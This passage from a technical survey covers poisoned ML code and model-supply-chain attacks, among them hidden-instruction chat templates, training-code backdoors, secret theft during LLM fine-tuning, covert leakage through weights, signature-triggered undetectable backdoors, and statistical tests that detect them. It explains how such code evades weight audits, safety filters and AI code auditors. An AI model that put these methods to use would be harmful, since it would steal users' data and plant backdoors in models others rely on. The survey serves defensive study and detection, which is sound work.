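Here v is the vector and r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. The product v · r measures how much of v points along r, and the formula subtracts that part. Subtracting it closed about 82% of the gap between the poisoned and the honest vectors, and hardly affected the advertised function. The researchers then designed a new attack that kept the vector's similarity to the anti-refusal direction below 0.10. In the one case they tested, the attack succeeded 5.7% of the time, barely more than the 4.3% for an honest vector.

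The defence depends on knowing which direction to remove. A defender can estimate the refusal direction from harmful and harmless prompts, but would have to guess which brand a plug-in promotes. Used on Yan and colleagues' plug-in, the defence would remove the advertised safety feature and probably leave the brand promotion in place. Yan and colleagues propose their own defence, Scrubbing, which looks for unusual changes to the activations as the model runs. They report that it cuts the attack's success by 80%, but don't give the results behind that figure or enough detail to repeat the procedure.

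### Where an inspector would have to look

| Attack | What the attacker ships | Trigger | What an inspector would have to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood direction | A block of numbers, a small network and code to apply them | None needed | The code between the text encoder and the denoiser |
| Chat template | An altered template, usually inside the model file | A phrase in the user's message, in the versions tested | The template in the exact file that the program loads |
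| Gated steering plug-in | Two vectors and a gate | A shopping question | The plug-in file and any code it runs while loading |
| Poisoned steering vector | A vector and its example texts | None, but the harm appears only with harmful requests | The vector itself, by comparing it with the refusal direction |

The template is the easiest to inspect because it is text. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that compares a template with the model developer's official one and shows every added line, though it also shows honest publishers' changes. The file with the mood direction contains 78,848 numbers and no indication of what they do. The code that adds those numbers to every prompt is easier to recognise as suspicious, since an ordinary pipeline has no such step.

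All of this assumes that the attacker's change is stored in the file that would normally contain it. A poisoned package can instead load a genuine template and alter the finished text in memory, or add a steering vector that the user never installed. An inspector who compared the model file, the template and the plug-in with their official versions would find no differences, and would have to read the package's code or examine the program while it runs to detect the tampering.

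## Poisoned training code that plants backdoors or leaks data

A poisoned package that runs while a developer trains a model can do damage that stays in the weights after the developer removes the package. This can affect people who use the finished model but never install the package. A developer who has checked every training example has little reason to suspect the model.

### Teaching a model a second task

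During training, a program shows the model examples and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are. It then computes the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and uses it to adjust the weights to reduce the loss. Whoever writes the loss computation therefore strongly influences what the model learns.

In 2020, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov exploited this in an early full study of attacks that rely on code alone. Their poisoned code makes altered copies of the training examples as they pass through, and gives the copies the attacker's labels. It might add a small pattern to a photograph of a dog, for instance, and label the copy "hen". The code computes one loss for the originals and another for the copies, and returns a mixture:

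total loss = *a* × ordinary loss + *b* × hidden loss

Here *a* and *b* add up to 1. If *b* is too small, the model doesn't learn the backdoor, and if it is too large, the model gets worse at its ordinary task. The right values depend on the data and the model, which the attacker never sees, so the code calculates them during training. It uses the multiple gradient descent algorithm, an existing method that computes a gradient for each loss and chooses *a* and *b* to make the weighted sum of the two gradients as short as possible.

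Suppose a model has only two weights, and the gradient is (2, 0) for the ordinary loss and (0, 1) for the hidden one. The shortest weighted sum of the gradients is (0.4, 0.8), with *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.8. A small step against this direction reduces both losses at the same rate, since 2 × 0.4 = 1 × 0.8. If *a* and *b* were both 0.5, the ordinary loss would fall four times as fast as the hidden one.

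The main experiment used ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The researchers trained an image classifier from scratch and made it label any picture with a certain nine-pixel pattern as a hen. The backdoored classifier identified 65.3% of ordinary test pictures correctly, the same share as a classifier trained with clean code. It labelled 99% of the marked pictures as hens, while the clean classifier labelled 0% of them as hens.

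The attacker doesn't always have to alter the input to trigger a backdoor. In another test, the code taught a classifier of film reviews to label every review that mentions the director Ed Wood as positive. The classifier did so 98% of the time, and its overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 91.4% without the backdoor. A reviewer could trigger the backdoor unknowingly by mentioning Wood in a negative review. The researchers also gave a model that counts faces in photographs a hidden ability to identify four particular people, with 62% accuracy.

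The automatic balancing seems to matter less than the paper suggests. The researchers tested it on a model that read two-digit numbers and had two backdoors, one for adding the digits and one for multiplying them. They state that balancing improved accuracy on the ordinary task by at least 3%, but their results show a gain of 1.5 percentage points, from 94.5% with fixed, equal proportions to 96.0% with balancing. The model still learned both backdoors with fixed proportions, at 93% and 94% accuracy. An attacker who wanted only a simple backdoor probably wouldn't need the balancing algorithm.

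These experiments are now mostly of historical interest. The models were small, and the researchers based their case on how developers tested popular training libraries in 2020, when the tests checked the shape of the loss but not its value. The paper also proposed a defence that compares the model's calculations during training with a signed record of the expected ones. Later researchers used the idea of a hidden second task to leak information.

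### Revealing whose records a model was trained on

In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training set. Membership alone can be sensitive information. If a hospital trains a model on cancer patients' records, anyone who confirms that a person's record was in the training set learns that person's diagnosis.

Ordinary membership inference works because models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on, but the difference is often slight. In *A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models*, Chen and Pattabiraman (2025) poisoned the training code to make this difference unmistakable. Their attacker supplies the code, never sees the training, and can only query the finished model. The attacker must already have an exact copy of the record whose membership is being tested.

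For each training picture, the poisoned code computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one pixel does. It uses the hash as the seed for a second, secret picture made of random noise, and trains the model on both. Noise has no features to learn from, so the model can only memorise it. To check later whether a picture was in the training set, the attacker runs it through the same calculation and sends the resulting noise picture to the model. If the model gives the expected label with high confidence, the original picture was in the set.

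A first version of this idea worked only moderately well because of the model's normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network using their average and spread. Photographs and noise have very different averages, so mixing them distorted both. The researchers gave the noise pictures separate normalisation layers, which raised the share of training records the attacker could identify from about 52% to 99.8% across all their settings.

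These percentages assume the attacker wrongly names one in every 1,000 people whose records were not in the training set. In the main comparison, on five sets of images, the best ordinary test identified 13.0% of the training records of a model trained with clean code. Given 1,000 people whose records were in the training set and 1,000 whose records were not, it would correctly name about 130 and wrongly name one. With poisoned code and the secret pictures, the attacker would correctly name nearly all of the first 1,000, again with one mistake.

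A developer who ran the ordinary privacy test on the poisoned model would find nothing wrong, because the test identified 12.9% of the records, about the same as for the clean model. The test queries the model with the record itself or slight variations of it, and the model's outputs for those have hardly changed. The extra information is in its outputs for the noise pictures, and only someone who knows how the code makes those pictures can query the model with them.

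Chen and Pattabiraman also built their attack into training code that included SELENA, a privacy defense. The ordinary test then identified only 1.7% of the records, so the model looked unusually private, but the attacker could still identify 99.7%. Passing the ordinary test is therefore weak evidence that a model is private if the person who wrote the training code is under suspicion.

The attack does leave other traces. Training took 165 minutes instead of 85, and a faster version, which replaced some of the real pictures with noise instead of adding noise to the set, took 108. The researchers argue that users rarely know how long training should take. This is plausible for the beginners they have in mind, but a team that trains the same model every week would surely notice if the time doubled.

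Differentially private training, which limits how much any one example can influence the weights and usually also adds noise, was effective but made the model less accurate. With a strict limit and no added noise, the attacker's success fell to 4.7% and accuracy fell by 14%. A countermeasure that sacrifices less accuracy is to alter each record slightly before training, so that its hash no longer matches that of the attacker's copy. Chen and Pattabiraman acknowledge that they have not tried this kind of code-poisoning attack outside the laboratory and know of no earlier researchers who have.

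### Storing pictures in the weights

With membership inference, an attacker can learn whether a record they already have was in the training data. Other poisoned training code makes the model store training records that the attacker has never seen.

In federated learning, each participant trains a shared model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the weights, which should keep the data private. In *Hidden Data Privacy Breaches in Federated Learning*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2024) assumed that the central server also supplies the training code. They poisoned that code so that a hidden second model, which shares weights with the ordinary one, memorised the participant's pictures. The server could then recover up to about 512 small pictures per attack, or about 64 at higher resolution.

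In *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem*, Kim, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) used a more direct method called GradLock. Their code writes training pictures into some of the weights before training, then keeps those weights fixed while the rest of the network learns to compensate for them. A colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 numbers, so the 100 pictures in their experiments would take up about 1.2 million weights. They advise using no more than 60% of a layer, to protect the model's accuracy.

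The recovered pictures were practically identical to the originals, with an SSIM of 1.000. They remained recognisable after the researchers compressed the weights to 8 bits or removed 30% of them, although the pictures lost some colour when weights were removed. An earlier method hid data in the last binary digits of each weight, but that data did not survive such changes. GradLock's attacker needs access to the weights, so the method suits published models, or secure research environments that release trained models but not the data.

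Kim and colleagues also tested whether people would notice the malicious code, and 93.3% of participants did not. This supports the assumption behind all these attacks that developers adopt training code without reading it closely.

### Stealing secrets during local fine-tuning

Companies often fine-tune a published language model, training it further on their own documents. Many do this offline on their own machines to keep the documents private. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, April 2026) showed that a malicious model can still steal passwords and keys from those documents.

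The attacker publishes a model and the Python code that defines its structure. The victim controls the data, the training scripts and the machine, but has to run the attacker's code to load the model, typically by turning on trust_remote_code. The victim then fine-tunes the model and offers it as an online service. The attacker uses that service as an ordinary user and sees only the text of its replies.

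Li and colleagues found that nearly half of the 60 leading text-generation models on Hugging Face require users to run code from the repository. This is far above the share that Siddiq and colleagues found across the whole site, perhaps because the developers of prominent models are more likely to try new designs.

Language models don't reliably memorise a random string that appears only once among thousands of documents. The poisoned code therefore scans the tokens passing through the model during fine-tuning for patterns typical of secrets, such as the words and symbols that usually surround an access key. It numbers each secret and repeatedly trains the model to reply with that secret when someone asks for it by number. Without the repetition, the recovery rate in one test fell from 99.75% to zero.

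Once the service is online, the attacker asks for one number after another. Models often output made-up but plausible strings, so the poisoned code also trains the model to memorise a check code calculated from each secret. If the secret and the check code in a reply don't match, the attacker discards the reply.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on three kinds of data. They counted a secret as recovered only if every character of the secret and its check code was correct.

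| Fine-tuning data | Secrets recovered | Score on the ordinary task, clean code | Score, poisoned code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming exercises | 98.4% | 0.622 | 0.616 |
| Medical questions | 100% | 0.166 | 0.162 |
| Emails to summarise | 99.1% | 0.241 | 0.234 |

The programming score is the share of test problems that the model solved at the first attempt, and the other two scores measure how much its text overlaps with a reference answer. The attack recovered at least 98.8% of the secrets from three larger models with 7 to 8 billion weights. The change in performance on the ordinary task varied more for these models, from a 6.0% loss to a 1.8% gain. An earlier attack, which tampered with a model's weights but not its code, recovered none of the secrets.

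Public datasets contain few real secrets, so the researchers added artificial ones. These made up about 0.37% of the tokens, matching the share of sensitive text they found in a collection of real emails from the energy company Enron. When they raised the share to 0.68%, recovery fell to 67% on the small model and 85% on one with 8 billion weights. The number of secrets affected recovery more than their length did, since each new secret needs its own entry in the model's memory.

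The researchers also tested the first stage, which finds the secrets, on unaltered Enron emails. The code found 98.9% of the sensitive passages, and about 16% of what it picked out was irrelevant. The complete attack has been shown to work only on artificial secrets, but the stage most likely to fail on real ones seems to work on them.

Fine-tuning took 13.8% longer with the poisoned code and used 0.55% more memory. The training loss the victim saw stayed close to normal.

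Checking the code also failed to expose the attack. Four static analysis tools, which examine code without running it, raised no alerts. The researchers then had two language models audit the code, Gemini 3 Pro 20 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 10 times. Neither model identified the theft or any poisoning in any of the 30 audits. Both described the code as unconventional engineering or routine data handling.

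The static tools' result is unsurprising, because they look for known patterns such as unsafe file loading, and this code only does arithmetic on numbers it is supposed to handle. The AI auditors' failure is more worrying, since they can in principle work out what the arithmetic is for. Ten audits is a small sample, though. If GPT-5.6 Sol had a 25% chance of catching the theft in each audit, it would still miss it in all ten about one time in 18. Stronger models have also appeared since. Li and colleagues concede that a person who carefully traced how data moves through the code might discover the theft.

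Differentially private training stopped the attack completely but removed more than half of the improvement expected from fine-tuning. The researchers add that the malicious code could detect and disable this protection because it runs in the same program. A simpler precaution is to remove passwords and keys from the documents before training, though this often fails. In 2024, South Korea's privacy regulator found national identity and credit-card numbers in the training data of six AI providers.

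### A malicious extension to the model runtime

A runtime is software that runs a model's calculations efficiently on a particular kind of chip. Most runtimes accept extensions from outside developers because no single company can support every chip. To be fast, an extension has to read and change the model's numbers directly. In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) built a malicious extension for ONNX Runtime, a widely used runtime that Microsoft develops. The victim's training script, data and model can all be genuine, and the victim only has to install the extension, perhaps believing it will speed up training.

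The extension reads the weights and gradients at every step of training and can act based on their values. Both of the paper's main attacks involve an accomplice outside the victim's organisation, who agreed on a secret with the extension's author beforehand. The extension opens no network connection.

One attack steals the training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. Developers often keep these settings private because finding good ones takes a lot of computing. Rahaman and colleagues estimate that the search can take up to 20 days of computing for LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from 2023.

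The extension has to convey only 14 bits. The researchers allowed 37 possible learning rates, which take 6 bits, three types of optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights), which take 2 bits, and four values for each of three other settings, which take 2 bits each. When training ends, the extension records each bit by making tiny changes to a group of 1,024 weights, some up and some down in a secret pattern. The accomplice downloads the published model and adds up each group according to the same pattern, and the sum shows whether the bit is 0 or 1. If somebody later adjusts the weights, the small random changes from that adjustment mostly cancel out in the sum.

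The accomplice recovered every bit in all 57 runs, which covered five language models and four sets of text. The models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, changed by at most 0.0024. If the developer doesn't publish the weights, the extension can train the model to answer certain innocent-looking questions with agreed code words. The accomplice then recovered all the settings by asking the online service nine questions.

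The paper probably exaggerates the value of the stolen settings, because it compares the best settings with ones picked at random. On one set of text, LLaMA-2-7B had a perplexity of 11 with the best settings and 385 with the random ones. But its perplexity was 24.6 before any fine-tuning, so the random settings had badly damaged the model. A competent rival would start from published advice and get much closer to 11.

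The other attack makes a backdoor work with a single poisoned training example. Somebody who can add a few pictures to a public dataset usually can't add enough to plant a backdoor. In this attack, the accomplice contributes one picture with a faint hidden mark. The extension detects the mark, feeds the picture into training repeatedly, and multiplies its effect on the weights by five. The backdoor's success rate rose from 0.3% to 97.2% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and from 0.1% to 92.9% on ImageNet. The ImageNet result contradicts the paper's statement that one picture achieves over 97% on every dataset. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than 2%.

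The paper's amplification figures also seem inconsistent. By default, the extension repeats the picture 200 times at five times the normal strength, which multiplies its weight by 1,000. According to the paper, this raises the poisoned share of the data from 0.02% to 20%. But one picture is only 0.002% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, and the same factor would raise that to 2%. The researchers may have used a smaller training set or many more repetitions. With ImageNet's 1.28 million pictures, reaching 20% would take about 51,000 repetitions at the same strength, which should noticeably lengthen training.

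Five malware scanners did not identify the extension as malicious. Rahaman and colleagues point out that the scanners' public rules don't cover malicious runtime extensions, so the test shows a gap in the rules and is little evidence of how well the scanners find what they were designed to find. The researchers also tried to detect the attack from summaries of each layer's activity and timing, but this detector scored 0.492 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

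What an extension can do depends on the runtime. In ONNX Runtime's training mode, it can access gradients just before the weights change, whereas an extension to TensorRT, NVIDIA's runtime for finished models, receives only the numbers meant for its own step. Both main attacks are also limited because they need an accomplice, but the paper describes others, such as quietly sabotaging training, that the extension can carry out alone.

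### Why accuracy tests pass

Developers usually judge a trained model by how well it performs its intended task, and the poisoned models perform almost as well as clean ones.

| Attack | Measure of ordinary performance | Clean code | Poisoned code | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in an ImageNet classifier | Accuracy | 65.3% | 65.3% | 99% of marked pictures labelled "hen" |
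| Backdoor in a film-review classifier | Accuracy | 91.4% | 91.3% | 98% of reviews that mention Ed Wood rated positive |
| Membership inference, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 88.5% | 88.1% | All training records identified |
| Secret theft, medical questions | Overlap with reference answers | 0.166 | 0.162 | All secrets recovered |
| Theft of settings, GPT-2 | Perplexity (lower is better) | 37.1 | 37.1 | All 14 bits recovered |

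The difference for film reviews is five of the 5,000 reviews in the test set, which is less than the ordinary variation in training. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov measured how a lighter version of this attack affected accuracy, it ranged from 90.7% to 91.4% with clean code and from 90.4% to 91.2% with poisoned code, so a developer who saw a result of 91% could not tell which code had produced it.

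Some losses were larger. Membership inference reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100, a harder image dataset, from 62.0% to 59.1%, and secret theft lowered one model's programming score by 6.0%. But a developer could detect even these losses only by training the same model with clean code, and a developer who had clean code would probably have used it already.

The attacks can leave ordinary performance intact partly because the hidden task involves inputs that a normal test set rarely contains. Only a few of the test reviews mentioned Ed Wood, and no normal test set includes the noise pictures that reveal membership. Large networks also have room to memorise the extra task. When Chen and Pattabiraman shrank their model from 36.5 million weights to 0.57 million, the attacker could identify only 45% of the training records, but the model's ordinary errors rose by more than 23% even with clean code.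 Li and colleagues likewise recovered more secrets from a larger model when there were many to store. A developer could make these attacks harder by choosing a smaller model, but would give up some accuracy.

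## Why prompt and output filters miss poisoned code, and when they do not

Companies that run generative models usually check prompts before they reach the model and results before they reach the user. Some also audit the weights, for example by comparing the file's hash with the developer's. All these checks can pass while poisoned code is running. A tester can often catch one such attack, DiffusionHijack, by running the same prompt twice, although You et al., who developed it, conclude that it is "inherently undetectable". Their description does fit some other poisoned packages.

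### The argument and its premises

The argument for undetectability has four premises:

1. The monitor sees only prompts and finished outputs.
2. The poisoned code leaves the prompt unaltered.
3. The honest model could have produced each output.
4. The weights match the official release.

If all four premises are true, a weight audit finds nothing, a prompt filter receives nothing unusual, and no single output proves tampering with the pipeline. Noise replacement fits these premises well because the genuine pipeline would have made the same picture if it had drawn the same noise.

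The argument applies less well to other attacks. A poisoned chat template adds a hidden instruction after the user has typed, so whether the second premise holds depends on where the filter is placed. The instruction is absent from the user's message but present in the full text sent to the model, so only a filter that checks the full text has a chance to catch it.

The third premise can fail when poisoned code changes a pipeline's settings. *FARE* (Yao and Juarez, 2026) trained a detector on 100,000 pictures from one approved generator to flag any picture that didn't fit, and set it to wrongly flag 1% of genuine pictures. The detector caught 98.3% of pictures when Stable Diffusion 2.1 was cut from 20 denoising steps to 5, and 80.9% when it was cut to 10. The model was unchanged, so a single picture can sometimes reveal a change in the pipeline. *FARE* did not test noise replacement, which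 changes no settings and would probably leave no such trace.

Even where all four premises hold, they concern one output at a time. Many outputs together can provide evidence of poisoning that a single output can't, just as one toss landing heads is consistent with a fair coin but a hundred heads in a row are good evidence that the coin isn't fair.

### Detection as telling two distributions apart

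For a given prompt, let P be the distribution of outputs from the honest pipeline and Q the distribution from the pipeline under suspicion. Detecting a change means collecting outputs and testing whether P and Q differ. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, define the problem this way for language models accessed through an online service. A test's false-alarm rate is how often it flags an honest pipeline, and its power is how often it flags an altered one.

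A common measure of how far apart two distributions are is the total variation distance:

TV = ½ · Σ |P(k) − Q(k)|

The sum is over every possible output *k*, or over categories of output. Suppose a clean pipeline, prompted for a car, makes 50% of the cars grey, 30% red and 20% blue, and a poisoned one makes 30% grey, 50% red and 20% blue. The distance is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2 + 0) = 0.2.

Total variation also equals the largest difference between P and Q in the probability of any result. An attacker who wants more red cars therefore cannot raise their share by more than the total variation distance. Nor can an attacker strongly steer the outputs for ordinary prompts while leaving their distribution almost unchanged. A tester can measure any increase the attacker achieves, but only by trying the right prompts, looking at the right feature and collecting enough outputs.

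### Theft

A package that only steals files or passwords leaves the output distributions P and Q identical, so no number of outputs can reveal the tampering. Every reply that passed through a hijacked copy of LiteLLM, for example, could have been word for word what the genuine package would have returned. To detect this kind of attack, a defender has to look at the files the program opens and the addresses it contacts.

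A package can also leak information through its random numbers without changing how the outputs are distributed. For example, it can draw noise from a good generator but take the seeds from a list that only the attacker knows. In practice, no tester can distinguish the resulting pictures from those of an untampered package. The attacker can reproduce the noise, which might help reconstruct a user's prompt from a published picture, but has not steered what the picture shows.

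Some stolen data appears in a model's outputs. In the attack on fine-tuning by Li and colleagues, the finished model reveals stolen secrets in its replies, so a filter that recognises access keys might block some of those secrets.

### A filter inside the package it is meant to check

Stable Diffusion's safety checker is a filter inside the Diffusers package. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) describes, from its source code, how the original version works. The filter uses CLIP to compare each picture with 17 unsafe concepts, and the pipeline blacks out the picture if its similarity to any concept exceeds that concept's threshold. If the picture is close to any of three additional "special care" concepts, the filter lowers the thresholds for the 17 unsafe concepts.

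The filter's thresholds, stored concepts and comparison are in the same program as the poisoned code, which can change a threshold, change the filter's verdict, or swap the picture after the check. The user then learns nothing from the filter's approval, and the attacker no longer needs the third premise, because the output can be any picture.

Running the filter as a separate program on another machine makes it independent again, but only if the user gets the picture from the filter. If the pipeline sends one copy to the filter and another to the user, the copies may differ. Even an independent filter checks only one picture at a time. It can block forbidden content whatever the cause, but it will not detect a change that makes a thousand acceptable pictures slightly gloomier.

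### Rare triggers and the 2022 theorem

Poisoned code can behave honestly except under some rare condition. If that condition holds for a fraction *f* of the prompts that a tester tries, then *n* independent tests all miss it with probability

(1 − f)ⁿ

If a trigger condition holds for one in 10,000 prompts, 1,000 tests have about a 90% chance of missing it, and a tester needs about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of meeting it at least once. If the trigger is a phrase that no tester thinks of, the chance of meeting it is zero, however many tests they run.

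Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that an attacker can make such a trigger practically impossible to find by testing. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The company hides a mechanism in the classifier that tests on ordinary applications do not reveal. It then sells loan applicants a small change to their application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, that guarantees approval.

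A simple version of the mechanism divides the numbers in the input into *n* groups and checks whether the count of non-negative numbers in each group is odd or even. The backdoor activates only if all *n* results match a secret pattern, which happens by chance with probability 2⁻ⁿ. With 40 groups, that is about one in a trillion. But anyone who inspects the model learns the pattern and can use the backdoor too.

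The full version uses a digital signature scheme. The holder of the private key can sign a message, and anyone with the public key can verify the signature but cannot feasibly forge one. The backdoored model treats its input as three parts: the main content *w*, a single bit *y*, and a string *s* that may be a signature.

- If *s* is a valid signature of *w* and *y*, the model gives whichever answer *y* selects.
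- Otherwise, it gives the honest model's answer.

A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two models differ, so no efficient tester can tell which model it is querying. Seeing signed inputs doesn't help anyone produce new ones.

The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, as most of modern cryptography does. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The theorem also assumes that the tester has limited computing time and can only submit inputs and read the answers. The input must be long enough to contain a signature, and someone with the signing key has to prepare it.

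The theorem is about classifiers, but the construction only adds a check beside an existing model, so it would work just as well in a pipeline package. It would be easier to implement there, because ordinary code routinely verifies signatures, which is awkward to do with a neural network.

For poisoned packages, the theorem's most important assumption is that the backdoor needs a signed input. An attacker can send one to a public chatbot or an online loan service, but someone running Stable Diffusion at home types their own unsigned prompts, which would never activate this backdoor. To affect this user, an attacker needs a trigger that the user will set off unknowingly, such as a shopping question or the phrase "please answer precisely", and a tester can set that off too. The theorem's guarantee therefore applies to backdoors that only the attacker and their accomplices can use, not to those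 that victims' ordinary prompts activate.

The theorem also does not rule out detecting the backdoor by reading the code. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that someone who examines the model may discover the signature-based backdoor. A reviewer would find a signature check that an image or text pipeline has no obvious need for, though they could not activate the backdoor themselves.

### Backdoors that survive inspection of the weights

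The same paper describes another kind of backdoor, which no efficient tester can detect even with all the weights and the training data. The malicious trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so a poisoned random number generator could in principle plant this backdoor during training. The proof applies to two kinds of network with a single hidden layer and needs stronger assumptions than the signature version. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes working code for one of them.

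Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in that construction, someone without the key can alter the model's answers at least as effectively as the person who planted the backdoor. Their own version works in deep networks and gives the key holder a provable advantage in making two very different inputs produce almost the same output. Even a tester with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish the backdoored weights from honest ones. However, the network's first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much. Many practical models don't meet these conditions.

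Data poisoning can't give an attacker the same protection. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studied backdoors whose trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels on poisoned examples. Training succeeds only if the model can learn the rule from those examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and recover the rule. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Both the attack and the reconstruction succeeded when the rule was learnable and stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

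The proof assumes the defender has labelled examples of the trigger, which may be hard to get in practice. It also excludes rules checked outside the model. A signature check in a pipeline package runs outside the model, so code poisoning can give an attacker a kind of secrecy that mislabelled data cannot.

### Two identical pictures

Consistent changes to the outputs are much easier to find than rare ones. DiffusionHijack's fixed block of noise is the clearest example, because it makes the pipeline return the same picture whenever someone repeats a prompt with the same settings. A tester can check for this by running one prompt twice and comparing the results.

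An untampered pipeline makes identical pictures only if it draws identical noise. With PyTorch's 32-bit seeds on ordinary processors, two freshly seeded runs draw the same noise only about once in 4.3 billion attempts. A quantum generator has no seed, and You et al. calculate a far smaller chance, 1 in 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶, that its noise would match their stored block. With either source, one match is overwhelming evidence that something has fixed the noise.

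You et al. used the test to demonstrate the attack in their paper, running the prompt "a photo of a cat sitting on a windowsill" three times and getting three pixel-identical pictures.

The test works only if no seed is set and no cache is in use. Some applications set a seed so that users can repeat a result, and some web services store a picture and return it when they receive the same prompt again. In either case, an untampered pipeline also produces matching outputs. Testing a language model also requires random token sampling and a prompt with a long answer, because an untampered model can easily give a short answer such as "yes" twice.

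Detecting the seeded version of DiffusionHijack may require restarting the program. If the poisoned code resets its random number generator before every picture, the pictures match within a single session. If it sets the seed only when the program starts, the pictures within a session differ, but the next session repeats the same sequence. The tester should also compare the first pictures from two separate sessions. A similarity score is safer than an exact file comparison because graphics hardware can introduce tiny differences.

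A larger stock of prepared noise would only delay discovery. If the code picked at random from 1,000 blocks of noise, a tester who repeated one prompt would have an even chance of seeing a duplicate within 38 pictures. The test fails if the code replaces the noise only for one prompt that the tester doesn't try, as with other attacks that use a rare trigger.

### A change of mood across many pictures

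The attack by Huang and colleagues makes pictures gloomier but doesn't produce duplicates. A tester has to measure how often the pictures look gloomy and compare that rate with a baseline, such as the 14.4% of untampered pairs that the judging model labeled "more negative".

Suppose the tester knows this baseline, *p*₀, and wants to detect a rise to *p*₁ with a two-sided false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 80%. A standard formula gives the approximate number of comparisons:

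n = [(1.96 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The 1.96 corresponds to the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 to the power. For a rise to 20%, the top of the fraction is 0.688 + 0.336, or 1.024, and the bottom is 0.056. Dividing gives 18.3, and squaring the unrounded result gives about 335 comparisons.

Detecting a rise to 80%, about the rate the real attack produced, takes fewer than ten comparisons. The formula is unreliable for such small numbers, but the exact probabilities can be calculated. A tester who makes four comparisons and raises the alarm if at least three come out "more negative" would do so 1.1% of the time at the baseline rate and 82% at the higher one.

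The attacker could alter only some of the pictures to bring the rate down.

| Share of pictures altered | "More negative" verdicts | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 80.2% | 4 |
| About 1 in 12 | 20% | 335 |
| 1 in 100 | 15.1% | About 22,600 |

At a rate of one picture in a hundred, the attack is very hard to detect but also does very little. A busy service could still make 22,600 comparisons, but a person at home would not.

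These numbers apply only if the tester knows the baseline exactly. If the tester has to estimate it from a new set of pictures made by an untampered pipeline, detecting the rise to 20% takes about 710 comparisons in each set. The baseline also depends on the subject. For the same image model, Huang and colleagues measured 9.2% for animals and 8.1% for natural scenes. A tester who switched from prompts about people to prompts about animals would see the rate fall by about five points even without tampering, which is nearly enough to hide the rise from 14.4% to 20%. The tester therefore has to keep the prompts the same and take the reference pictures from a trusted copy of the pipeline.

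The tester also has to think to measure mood. Checking twenty features, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, will produce one false alarm on average even when the pipeline is untampered, so a broad search needs a stricter threshold and more pictures.

### How such comparisons perform on real models

Researchers have mostly used these methods to find models that a provider has changed to save money. *DefaultShift* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 fast image models with the slower ones they were meant to replace. It used 192 prompts that did not specify an object's colour, generated 64 pictures per prompt with each model, and had a vision model name the colours. Individual pictures could look acceptable, but the distribution of colours had shifted by 0.054 to 0.303 in total variation, after correcting for sampling error. Two of the fast models made fewer grey objects and more in warm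 colours, and another did the opposite.

Scores for picture quality, agreement with the prompt and variety each accounted for less than 5% of the variation in colour shift. A company that monitored only those scores could have missed the shift.

The correction for sampling error is essential because two sets of pictures from the same model never match exactly. In the researchers' simulations with 64 pictures per prompt, the uncorrected distance averaged almost 0.2 when there was no real difference, and a test based on it raised a false alarm 98% of the time. A better method uses half the pictures to identify which colours have become more or less common, measures those changes in the other half, and then swaps the halves. With 64 pictures, it raised a false alarm 5.2% of the time and detected a real difference 92% of the time, up from 75% with 32 pictures.

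Two long replies are almost never identical, so Gao, Liang and Guestrin instead count how often they have the same token in the same position. They compare the average count for pairs within each set of replies with the average for pairs drawn across the two sets. With 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked models. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 gave a different distribution of replies from Meta's own weights.

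A provider may add a watermark or compress a model to save money, so a difference does not show that anyone attacked the service. Yao and Juarez acknowledge that their detector cannot tell a harmless change from a malicious one. For a user worried about poisoned code, a positive result is a reason to inspect the software.

A negative result is weaker evidence still, especially if only some outputs have changed. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the test did no better than chance when 20% of the replies came from a compressed model and the rest were genuine. Compression changes a model's replies only slightly, so a larger change would be easier to detect at the same proportion. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test by Gao, Liang and Guestrin to unofficial services offering well-known models, warns that a pass applies only to the samples tested.

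Testing outputs in small batches helps when every output has changed. With its false-alarm rate lowered to 0.1%, Yao and Juarez's detector caught 62.4% of single pictures from the wrong version of Stable Diffusion, but 98.3% of batches of five when it averaged their scores. Cheaper tests would let users check more often. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that looks for inputs where even a tiny change to a language model greatly alters the reply, then tests those inputs repeatedly. It costs a thirtieth as much as the next best method that uses only the replies.

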